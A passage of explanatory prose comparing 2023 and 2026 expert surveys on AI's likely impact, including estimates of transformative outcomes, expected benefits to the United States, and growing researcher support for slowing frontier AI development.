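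Impact on that scale can be good or bad, so a higher score doesn't mean a higher estimate of catastrophe. Experts gave an 11 per cent chance that AI would reach level 10, which is comparable to the arrival of a dominant species. The worried forecasters of 2023 started from that comparison, but in the 2026 survey 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

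Opinions about policy may be changing faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35 per cent of respondents said slower progress would make them more optimistic than the current speed or a faster one. The questions and samples differ, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. By 2026, researchers had also seen much more capable models and a real break-in at Hugging Face, and the survey can't separate the effect of those events from that of any warning or comparison.
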